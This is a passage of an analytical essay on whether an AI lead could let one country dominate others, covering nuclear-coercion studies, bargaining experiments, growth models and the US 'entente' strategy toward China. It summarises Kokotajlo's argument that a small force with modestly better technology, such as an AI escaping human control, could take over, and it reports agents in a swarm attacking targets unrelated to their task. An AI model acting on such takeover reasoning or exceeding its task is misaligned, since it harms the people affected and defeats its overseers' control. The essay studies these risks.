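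The Cairo Review essay replies that the leading Chinese developers are civilian companies, and that Washington ignores what AI could do for medicine or clean energy in China. It also warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan, in something like a preventive war, if it came to believe that American companies were about to gain a decisive advantage with chips made there. Defenders of the controls sometimes make that fear more reasonable. Chhabra's recommendations, for example, are meant to "maintain and extend American dominance in AI", and the testimony also accuses China's leaders of seeking dominance.

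Refusing to sell China a weapon, or a chip likely to end up in one, is hard to call domination, because the United States owes China no particular product and China can still build its own. The charge of domination is stronger when controls are meant to hold back a whole economy, or when a government cuts off supplies to win an unrelated dispute, as China did over tariffs. It is strongest when the controls affect companies in third countries. A Malaysian company that rents computers to a Chinese customer has threatened nobody, yet it must now satisfy officials in Washington because it cannot get comparable chips elsewhere. In 2025, European carmakers needed Beijing's permission to buy rare-earth magnets, though they had no part in the tariff dispute.

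## What statistical studies and experiments show about unequal power

The American atomic monopoly was a single case, and famous cases are a skewed sample. Some political scientists have therefore listed every crisis or threat of a certain kind and compared how they ended. Others have run laboratory experiments in which they gave some volunteers power over the rest.

### Do more weapons win more concessions?

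In January 2013, *International Organization* published two studies of nuclear weapons that reached opposite conclusions. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) examined crises between nuclear-armed states and found that those with larger arsenals more often got what they wanted. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) examined threats by states of all kinds and called nuclear weapons "uniquely poor instruments of compellence", or making another government change what it is doing. Sechser and Fuhrmann gave fuller figures in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book.

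| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, 1950–2001, giving 52 observations | 210 threats of force to back a demand, 1918–2001, giving 242 pairs of states |
| What counts as success | The state achieved its basic goals in the crisis | The target met every demand and the challenger used no force |
| Success with the advantage | 53% (the state with more warheads) | 20% (challengers with nuclear weapons) |
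| Success without it | 15% (the state with fewer) | 32% (challengers without them) |

Kroenig treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks, in which both sides let the danger of war grow until one backs down. He argues that the side with more warheads would suffer less in a war, so it can hold out longer. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that a state can't use nuclear weapons to seize a city or rescue hostages, only to destroy them. They add that using the weapons would badly hurt the attacker, through sanctions and new enemies, and that a state seldom needs something it has always lived without enough to accept that harm.

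After controlling for conventional strength, the stakes and other differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimated that a threat had a 41% chance of success if the state making it had no nuclear weapons and a 29% chance if it did. The gap could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. The study found no sign that they help either, but the dataset includes only ten successful threats by nuclear states, so a modest benefit would be easy to miss.

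Much of the disagreement is about what counts as winning. Kroenig took most of his outcomes from the International Crisis Behavior project, an academic database. About 85% of its crises involve no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American planes carried Belgian paratroopers into the Congo to rescue hostages, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither country had demanded anything of the other. In a blog exchange, Sechser and Fuhrmann added that many of the other victories were successes for deterrence. When China held military exercises near Taiwan in 1995–96, the United States sent warships and China did not attack, but the United States had not made China give anything up.

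Kroenig (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, answered that the distinction between compellence and deterrence often breaks down. The Cuban missile crisis was compellence if the status quo was the situation after the Soviet missiles arrived, and deterrence if it was the situation just before. This is a fair point about Cuba, but the distinction still matters to a weaker country. Both studies could be right, since a larger arsenal might help its owner defend what it has without helping it take anything from others.

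Kroenig was more convincing on another point. Sechser and Fuhrmann had pointed out that the side with more warheads won only 10 of the 20 crises, no better than chance. But in many crises nobody won, so the useful comparison is with the weaker side, which did much worse. Kroenig also noticed that, oddly, states with stronger conventional forces were *less* likely to make successful threats in his critics' data. Sechser had suggested a reason in a 2010 article, "Goliath's Curse". A government that gives in to a very strong neighbour can expect further demands, so it has more reason to resist the first one. Finland reasoned this way about Stalin in 1939. If Sechser is right, a strong state's inability to credibly promise that it will make no further demands weakens even its threats.

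Kroenig's result was also fragile. Its p-value was 0.003, meaning that if arsenals made no difference, a link that strong would appear by chance about three times in a thousand. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, found a coding error in the calculation. Correcting it raised the p-value to 0.039, and a better adjustment for the small number of cases raised it to 0.072, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. With that adjustment, the p-value also stayed above the cut-off when almost any single crisis was left out. They found that the ability to strike back after an attack predicted success more reliably than a larger arsenal did, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises.

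In *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* (2023), Abby Fanlo and Sukin asked how large an advantage had to be before it helped. They repeated the analysis for every possible definition of a lopsided crisis, and found that superiority helped only when the definition included states with arsenals of similar size. Sukin reports in the Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023) that where one side had at least 18 times as many weapons as the other, the weaker side deterred the stronger 82% of the time. Where the ratio was 50 or more, the stronger side always failed, with one arguable exception. Few crises were that unequal, so reclassifying one or two could change these percentages a lot.

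Fanlo and Sukin think a badly outgunned government usually gives way before a crisis begins, unless giving way would threaten its survival. The lopsided crises that do occur therefore involve unusually determined weak states, so Fanlo and Sukin don't conclude that weakness is an advantage. Downes and Glaser (2024) argue more generally in *Compelling with the Bomb* that states weigh their interests and forces before entering a confrontation, so the states that remain in it as it escalates tend to be similar in both.

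This is a serious problem for anyone using these studies to reassure weaker countries. Sechser and Fuhrmann did check whether nuclear states had picked harder fights, and found the opposite. Territory or leadership was at stake in 51% of nuclear states' demands, compared with 72% of other states' demands. Some of the nuclear states' failed demands were for things the target could easily have given up, such as the crew of the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship that North Korea captured in 1968. Sechser and Fuhrmann also modeled both whether a state would make a threat and whether the threat would work, and got much the same answer. But no dataset of threats can include a concession that a frightened government made before anyone threatened it.

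Other critics reject the statistical approach altogether. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that crises are unique events, shaped by personalities and miscalculations, and that researchers should not treat them as interchangeable data points. In an essay for Good Authority, Sechser and Fuhrmann defended statistics as a way to find patterns that a few famous cases would not reveal. They are right that counting cases can disprove a general claim, such as the claim that a bigger arsenal reliably wins concessions. But it is much less useful for predicting what a particular leader could extract from a particular rival.

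### Is war rarer between unequal states?

An old argument for a balance of power is that neither side will attack if neither expects an easy win. Supporters of the opposite view, power preponderance, think peace is safest when one side is far stronger, because the weaker side does not dare to fight and the stronger side does not need to.

Studies of pairs of states mostly find that war is less likely when one side is much stronger. In *The War Ledger* (1980), A.F.K. Organski and Jacek Kugler examined the leading powers from 1860 to 1975. They found major wars only when two rivals were roughly equal and one was overtaking the other, and even then only about half the time. Stuart Bremer's "Dangerous Dyads" (1992) covered pairs of states of every size from 1816 to 1965 and ranked six conditions that made war more likely. Sharing a border ranked first, having no alliance second, and the absence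 of overwhelming preponderance fifth.

When researchers studied the great powers as a group instead of in pairs, the pattern was less consistent. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey found in 1972 that the nineteenth century had been more peaceful when power was evenly spread, and the twentieth when it was concentrated. Håvard Hegre offered a partial explanation in 2008. A wide gap in power makes conflict between two given states less likely, but powerful states can fight farther from home and so get into more conflicts overall. A leader can therefore be at peace with almost every weaker country and still fight more often than any other country, much as the United States did after the Cold War.

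Peace between unequal states may also mean only that the weaker one has submitted. Standard datasets classify a conflict as a war only if it kills at least 1,000 soldiers. In March 1939 Germany occupied Prague after threatening to bomb it, and in June 1940 the Soviet Union issued ultimatums to Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, home to about six million people in total, and took them over. None of these takeovers met the threshold, so a researcher who measured only war would record them as evidence that inequality keeps the peace.

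Robert Powell used a 1996 model to show why neither equal nor unequal power ensures peace. War is least likely when each side's share of the benefits matches what it could expect to win by fighting. On this account, a new technological lead is most dangerous while the old division of benefits is still in place, and we cannot tell from the peace that follows whether the weaker side wanted it.

### Facing a rival about to grow stronger

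Historians can rarely show that a government attacked because it feared a future shift in power, since it usually had other motives too. A laboratory experiment can create the shift and remove the other motives. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley had volunteers divide a resource for real money in a game where bargaining strength changed over time, and varied how likely the game was to continue.

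Most research on repeated games suggests that people cooperate better if they expect to meet again. Tingley's model predicted the reverse, for the same reason that a declining state in Powell's analysis prefers war if it looks far enough ahead. The results supported the model, as players wasted more when the game was more likely to continue. In 2014 Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas found the same pattern in a different game, where the winner of a fight gained an advantage in later rounds. Their finding makes it less likely that Tingley's result depended on the particular rules of his game, though their study was not an exact replication.

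*Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (2017) reports two further experiments by Jonathan Renshon, Julia Lee and Tingley. They measured the electrical conductivity of participants' skin, which rises with emotional arousal, while the participants learned about changes in bargaining power. Again, people rejected offers when they expected the other side to grow stronger.

But players also trusted each other more than the theory predicts. In "Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution", groups could settle a dispute by a nonbinding procedure, so the loser could ignore the result and fight. Many losers accepted it anyway. "When Parity Promotes Peace" (2014), by some of the same researchers, studied unequal players who could fight over a prize or agree to toss a coin for it. In theory, a player with a large advantage should refuse the coin toss, since fighting gives better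 odds. Yet offering the toss reduced fighting even between very unequal players, so some of the stronger players must have given up their advantage. The stakes were small, though, and people may be more ruthless when a country's survival is at risk.

### People who are given power

Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015), in "Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone", tested how leaders behave when nobody can resist them. Leaders decided how much money they and their followers would receive. They could choose a division that helped the group, or one that paid them more but shrank the total. The experimenters varied how many followers and how many options each leader had.

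In the first study, which had 478 participants, having more followers made leaders more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense, and so did having more options. Every leader had at least one follower, so at most half of the participants were leaders. The effect of options is more relevant here, because a technological lead also gives its holder more options.

A second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over several rounds. More honest people behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. This is discouraging for a rival judging a leader's promises, because it suggests that a leader could make a sincere promise and still break it later. Powerful leaders with high testosterone behaved worst, but that finding deserves less trust. A 2010 study of 42 people reported that standing in a "power pose" raised testosterone,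 but when Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated it with 200 people in 2015, they found no effect on hormones or risk-taking.

In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found in 2012 that feeling powerful made people more selfish if morality mattered little to their sense of who they were, and less selfish if it mattered a great deal. This fits poorly with Bendahan's result on honesty, but the two teams measured different traits, and only Bendahan's followed leaders over repeated rounds.

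### From volunteers to governments

Students playing for small sums may not behave as ministers would. Joshua Kertzer tested a version of this objection in a 2022 review of 162 comparisons in which political elites and ordinary citizens had received the same experimental treatment. The two groups responded more alike than political scientists tend to assume, which makes the laboratory results more useful than they first appear, at least for understanding how individuals react to a choice.

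Where officials do differ from other people, they may be harder to bargain with. Brad LeVeck and colleagues (2014) recruited 102 policy and business leaders with an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy. The leaders played a game in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. They rejected low offers more often than students or the general public did. In Fearon's and Powell's models, a weaker state accepts anything better than war. A real government might refuse a humiliating offer even if refusal left it worse off, so a leader that offers only the minimum its rival should accept could start a war.

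Governments are also groups, and Tim Wildschut and colleagues (2003) found in a review of 130 laboratory comparisons that groups generally competed harder with each other than individuals did. But the leaders in Bendahan's experiment, unlike Truman and Eisenhower, had no courts, voters or allies to answer to, and their followers could not arm themselves or look for another leader. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the temptation that power creates than of how often a constrained government would give in to it.

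Another limitation of the statistics on past crises is that most of them concern nuclear weapons. Nuclear threats often fail because carrying them out would be so destructive that few people believe them. A state that could disable another country's air defences or power grid with little loss of life could make a much more believable threat. There is some evidence for this even among nuclear powers. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that they can sometimes coerce each other by threatening a limited conventional victory. Such opportunities should be rare, because the attacker has to win while holding back enough to avoid nuclear retaliation.

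## How large a lead must be to allow domination

Nuclear-armed states have rarely made other states obey them, despite a huge advantage in weapons. Yet in the early sixteenth century, long before Europe industrialised, small bands of Spaniards overthrew the two largest empires in the Americas. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2020) concludes that a small force can quickly conquer large parts of the world if its technology and cunning are "better but not that much better". Kokotajlo had in mind an AI system that escapes human control. The argument should apply at least as well to a government using AI, because a government starts with far more resources.

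### Three small invasions

| | Force | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, from 1519 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons at first | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Took the capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 soldiers at first | The Inca empire, larger still | Seized the emperor at their first meeting; Spanish control was complete by 1572 |
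| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, from 1506 | Usually about 1,000 European soldiers | Richer states, some with more cannons than he had | Took several of the main trading ports |

The invaders' equipment was good but not overwhelming. In a talk later in 2020, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said their guns took two minutes to reload and they mostly fought with swords. Many of Cortés's men gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

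Many people credit disease with the Spanish victories. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed a new Aztec emperor before Cortés returned to besiege the capital. In Peru an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, and his sons had fought a civil war over the throne. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. He has a point, because even if disease had killed nine-tenths of the Aztecs' subjects, the survivors would still have outnumbered the Spanish by hundreds to one. But an epidemic also kills commanders and stops harvests, and smallpox spared most of the Spanish, who had survived it as children. Albuquerque's victories are better evidence for Kokotajlo's conclusion because he won them without the help of an epidemic.

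Local allies explain more of the Spanish success. For the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so roughly 99% of his army was native. Many came from Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state at war with the Aztecs. Kokotajlo accepts this and argues that conquest is largely diplomacy, in which each victory attracts allies who help to win the next one. Despite relying on these allies, the Spanish ended up in charge and broke their treaties.

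Kokotajlo denies that he chose unusual successes, arguing that the Americas had no other empires of that size for the Spanish to fail against. But the Spanish did fail against smaller societies. The Mapuche of southern Chile had no emperor to kidnap, learned to fight on horseback, and kept their independence for centuries. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

Albuquerque sought control of sea trade, which was easier than ruling an empire. His ships could land soldiers at a port and supply them by sea, so he did not need to control the country behind it. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, while the large Indian states went on governing their own territory. Kokotajlo says Albuquerque had completed his plan to control Indian Ocean trade by 1513, but that year he failed to capture Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, and one of the main routes stayed open. Even in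 the Americas, the Spanish took much longer to establish their rule than to defeat the native empires. A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk points out that the conquistadors at first left most native rulers and tribute systems in place. In Peru, the Spanish needed forty years to end Inca resistance.

A modest technological lead was enough for the Spanish to break the Inca empire, which was divided and whose rulers did not know what the Spanish might do. The emperor agreed to meet Pizarro because he did not expect an ambush. The United States and China have studied each other for decades, so neither could easily surprise the other in this way, although an AI that invented unfamiliar tactics might make some surprise possible again.

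### Outgrowing everyone else

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technology and other strengths sufficient for their holder "to achieve complete world domination". A holder has this advantage even if it chooses not to use it. The standard is so high that neither Albuquerque nor the United States in 1948, with its 50 atomic bombs, met it.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson describes how a country could gain a dominant lead through economic growth, without attacking anybody. Economies have recently grown by roughly the same percentage each year, and if two countries grow at the same rate, the bigger one stays ahead by the same multiple. AI and robots that could do all human work might change this. A country could use its output to build more workers, which would produce more output, so its growth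 rate would rise as its economy expanded.

Davidson illustrates this with a formula in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years and k determines how fast output grows. Suppose a leader produces 60 units and everyone else together produces 40, with no trade or copying between them. If k is 0.001, the leader initially grows at 6% a year and the others at 4%.

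| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Everyone else ends up with 2% of the world's output, even though they get richer throughout and nobody attacks them. The formula gives the leader infinite output just before the end of year 17, so growth must hit physical limits before then. Davidson thinks output might eventually double in weeks, but acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

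Trade makes it harder for one country to pull ahead, because countries that trade freely grow like a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all the other countries had the same AI and traded with one another, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to pull ahead of the rest. Davidson thinks AI could raise the US share of world output to about 70%, by analogy with Britain, whose share rose eightfold during its industrial revolution. But Britain started from a tiny share and never produced much more than a tenth of world output. It is more plausible that a bloc could pull ahead, since the United States and its allies already produce over half.

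No country can make everything it needs, and a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. Davidson considers this a small loss if growth is so fast that the leader soon recovers. His formula suggests that the recovery time depends on when trade ends. In the example, cutting the leader's output from 60 to 20 at the start would triple the time until its growth became explosive, from about 17 years to 50. In year 15, the same proportional cut would lengthen the remaining wait from 20 months to five years. The leader therefore does better to wait, but waiting would give its trading partners 15 years to learn from it. Davidson also suggests reducing trade gradually or using the threat of ending it to get better terms.

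Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had developed. In the example, everyone else could keep 40% of world output if copying let them grow 50% faster than their size alone would allow, which at the start means 6% instead of 4%. Davidson expects a lot of copying because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. For instance, American companies could earn more by having their AI direct German workers in German factories, and the new machines would then be in Germany.

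To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid many of American companies' most profitable sales. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group had seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. In 2026, however, Washington was licensing some of those chips for sale to China.

The members of such a bloc would face a commitment problem. If 51 equal partners out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, so anyone invited to join should worry about being excluded later. Davidson answers that a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and that within a single country, the government could stop a part from breaking away.

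An economic lead might also fade once growth reached its limits and other countries caught up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make the lead permanent by claiming energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth. If each country claimed a share in proportion to its economy, the leader would only preserve dominance it already had.

### When a lead feeds itself

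Davidson's formula assumes that bigger economies grow faster. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, models how a lead in AI might produce that result. Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" when a lead keeps reinforcing itself and the follower cannot restore the balance in time, barring a large outside shock. A leader with this advantage might never use its wealth to coerce anyone.

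The model includes three gaps between a leader and a follower. Some versions add a fourth, in ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery.

| Gap | What widens it | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of AI | Experience gained by using AI widely; in some runs, better AI that speeds up AI research | Copying |
| Use of AI across the economy | Better AI | Imitation; a shortage of chips, data centres or electricity |
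| Hardware | Higher income, which pays for more of it | The follower's own investment; the spread of know-how |

A lead in using AI and a lead in AI quality can reinforce each other. Let β be how much a lead in use adds each year to the lead in quality, and ρ how much a lead in quality adds to the lead in use. When hardware is plentiful, the leader pulls away if βρ is greater than the product of the rates at which the two gaps would close on their own. If each gap would otherwise close at 20% a year, that product is 0.04. The follower then catches up if β and ρ are both 0.1, since βρ is 0.01, but the gaps keep widening if both are 0.3, since βρ is 0.09.

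When hardware is scarce, the leader can still pull away by spending its extra income on more hardware. This allows wider use of AI, which in turn improves the technology. The leader could also pull away through an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that the gap in quality grows by itself.

Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years. The leader started between three months and two years ahead. The ranges in the table come from running the model with capital that adjusts quickly and then slowly.

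| Length of head start | Runs in which the gap tends to close | Runs that reach a hundredfold gap in income |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but barely changed how often the follower caught up, which depended on the strength of the feedback. The remaining runs met Sytsma's conditions for a decisive advantage, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer, which few people would call decisive.

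These percentages are weak evidence of how likely such outcomes are in reality, because the ranges favour divergence. Sytsma let the rate at which a gap in quality changes on its own vary from −0.30 to +0.50, so more than 60% of the draws assumed an intelligence explosion, and those draws produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Both β and ρ could take any value from 0 to 1, which makes their product 0.25 on average. Without an intelligence explosion, the threshold that product had to exceed for divergence was at most about 0.11. Sytsma admits that β and ρ have no empirical basis.

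The model better supports the narrower conclusion that a lead can compound without an intelligence explosion. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 82 did so without one, nearly always through investment in hardware. The model assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and stays under control. It includes copying but not trade in goods between the two sides. Sytsma notes that if copying became easier as the gap widened, the gap would tend towards a very large but finite size.

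Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. One policy denied the leader advanced chips and slowed its building of hardware. Depending on its strength, this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 3 to 12% of the runs with an intelligence explosion and in 30 to 93% of the runs without one. Limiting where the leader could sell its AI was much less effective. A country with a fifth of the leader's income probably could not impose such controls unless it held a chokepoint like China's refining of rare earths. Earlier action generally worked better in the model, but a follower that acts early has less evidence that it needs to.

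### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

Even a hundredfold gap in income might not let the leader dominate the follower. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon generalises from this case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The argument is meant to cover artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) and even more capable systems.

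Before nuclear weapons, Fearon writes, an invader usually had to defeat a country's army before it could inflict the worst harm on the population, so a state's safety depended on its size, wealth and allies. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities even while its own army is losing. North Korea's population is less than half of South Korea's and about 7% of America's, but it can deter an invasion by either country as long as some of its weapons would survive a first attack.

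To invade a nuclear-armed state safely, a leader would have to destroy all its nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them on the way. AI might help to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores, but the attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps and could not be rehearsed in full. If the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, and each attempt were independent, its chance of destroying them all would be only 37%. To be 90% sure, it would need a 99.9% chance against each weapon. The defender can make this harder by using decoys or moving its weapons at random. A cyber-attack might instead disable the defender's communications, but probably only for a time, and a government can keep its most important systems off outside networks.

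Missile defence faces similar problems. A rival could overwhelm the defences with decoys and missiles that change course, or deliver its weapons in some other way. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. Fearon concludes that neither better weapons nor faster growth would let a leader conquer a nuclear state that had protected its forces well. The outcome of confrontations between nuclear powers would still depend heavily on which side cared more about the issue and was willing to run the greater risk.

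He concedes that he has no answer if AI could control the minds of a country's leaders, although he considers this fanciful. He also concedes that AI might help a state seize territory that its nuclear rival did not consider vital, or defeat a country without nuclear weapons. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so his argument applies to the rest of the world only where countries have nuclear-armed allies. Nuclear weapons also do little to protect a state from economic pressure, since hardly anyone would believe a threat of nuclear war over a refused shipment of chips.

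The more serious problem for Fearon is that his argument relies on rivals noticing a new danger and building something to counter it, which can take years. He points out that the leader would face delays too, because even a brilliant design needs factories and trained people. But if AI and robots could build those factories in months, the leader's delays would shrink while its rival's stayed much the same. A leader that far ahead might find and destroy weapons faster than its rival could hide or replace them.

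This reply is strongest if growth is as fast as Davidson thinks possible. In Sytsma's simulations with an intelligence explosion, a hundredfold income gap took about ten years on average to develop. In that time, a government that already had nuclear weapons could do a great deal to protect them. It would need only a few to survive an attack, so the attacker would have to be almost certain of destroying them all. Fearon's argument about invasion is therefore more convincing, unless the lead grows very quickly or the rival ignores it.

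### When only the belief is real

Fearon hopes his argument will persuade governments not to panic about a rival getting AGI first, but they may not believe him. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that peace depends less on how close AGI is or what it can do than on what leaders believe about it. A government that wrongly expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage has the same motive to attack the rival's AI projects as a government that is right.

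Soviet leaders prepared to defeat Reagan's missile shield, which never gave the United States the advantage they feared. A more frightened government might have done something worse. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that countries could enter an all-out race if they expect whoever gets AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

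Mueller does not think war is likely to follow. Leaders tend to avoid wars they know are very risky, and China might prefer to stay close behind the United States and steal or copy its advances. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AI built by a private company. But he advises a government that is ahead not to exaggerate how much AGI will increase its power. Even if Washington followed that advice, it might have little effect on what Beijing believes, because AI companies are heard more on the subject and attract investment by raising expectations.

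## The argument for negotiating over AI from a lead

Some people who strongly expect AI to give one country overwhelming power also think that such a lead could produce a settlement. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting that AI could match human experts by about 2027. He wanted the United States and its allies to get clearly ahead and then offer China a deal. He reasoned that Chinese leaders would see that they could not win and would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of AI. In return they would get its peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in China's affairs.

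That October Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed a similar strategy, which he called an "entente". A coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep chips from its adversaries and gain military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it, which Amodei compared to Atoms for Peace. Eventually even the coalition's worst enemies would do better to "give up competing with democracies". The entente mixes benefit sharing with domination, since China would presumably refuse those terms if it could. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the proposal at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) before attacking it.

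Two newer versions of the argument appeared on 14 May 2026. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) urges Washington to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but predicts they will go best when the United States is far ahead. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, was in Beijing for a summit when he said the United States and China could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He doubted they would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead.

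Anthropic's paper imagines two versions of the year 2028.

| | The United States extends its lead | China stays close |
|---|---|---|
| American policy | Closes gaps in chip controls and stops Chinese labs from copying American models | Leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls |
| Gap between the best models | 12–24 months and growing | A few months |
| World market | Chinese AI sells only to a small group of autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
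| Cyber-attacks | Democracies find and repair their weaknesses first | Chinese hackers get into more of other countries' infrastructure |
| Diplomacy | Washington has leverage over Beijing on AI rules, security and trade | Authoritarian governments shape the rules |

The paper's two scenarios leave out cases less convenient for its argument, in which the United States leads in AI but bullies other countries, loses control of its own AI or provokes an attack.

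By September Amodei had dropped the original entente's demand for rapid scaling. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, and proposes three steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, firms in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. A second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), still rejects a pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. It says Washington should seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which keeps the original entente's demand for chip controls.

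The argument depends on five claims:

1. The United States can win a large lead in AI and keep it.
2. The lead will give it time to make AI safe.
3. China will be readier to accept limits when it is far behind.
4. China will not attack American AI projects before the lead is complete.
5. The United States will use its strength to reach an agreement instead of doing without one.

### Winning a lead and keeping it

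Anthropic's own estimates show how quickly a lead can shrink. In written answers to Congress, Anthropic (2025) said that R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released that January, had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. In May 2026 Anthropic put the lead at "at least several months", which does not suggest a recovery to 18.

During this time the United States had far more compute. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that found Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. If so large an advantage in chips gave the United States a lead of only several months, there is reason to doubt that more chip controls would give it two years.

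Anthropic responds that Chinese labs kept up by getting around the controls. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia. The labs also used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them. If Washington closed these routes, the difference in compute should matter more. Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States would then have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry.

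Washington's November 2026 rule on rented chips restricted one of these routes. Copying through fraudulent accounts will be harder to stop, because a company that sells access to a model has to let customers see its answers. Anthropic also wants American AI to spread worldwide, which would give copiers more places to get those answers. A company can withhold its best model, as Anthropic did in April when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, but it earns less and most of the world doesn't benefit.

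A lead could still plausibly grow if AI does more of the research on new AI, because the side with more compute could run more experiments and find better methods sooner. But the evidence so far supports a lead of months, not the hoped-for one or two years.

### Time to make AI safe

According to Aschenbrenner, a country only two months ahead has no margin for safety, whereas one two years ahead can use part of its lead to slow down at the most dangerous stage. Anthropic similarly warns that in a close race companies would release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

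This is true, but the leader can use each month of its lead only once. If it is 18 months ahead and stops for a year to work on safety, it will be six months ahead when it starts again, unless its rival has slowed down too. The second and third claims are therefore in tension, because the more of its lead the United States uses for safety, the less it has left to bargain with.

A national lead also gives an individual company less time than it seems to. Even if China were two years behind, an American company that paused for six months could lose its customers to an American competitor. Amodei's second step is meant to solve this, but he admits that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. A longer lead over China will not make American companies slow down if they cannot agree to do so.

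The lead may also come too late. In September Amodei was alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. That could happen in 2027, before the commanding lead that Anthropic imagines for 2028.

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Researchers can now study dangerous behaviour directly, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. This was a sacrifice for the company, but in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures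 Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

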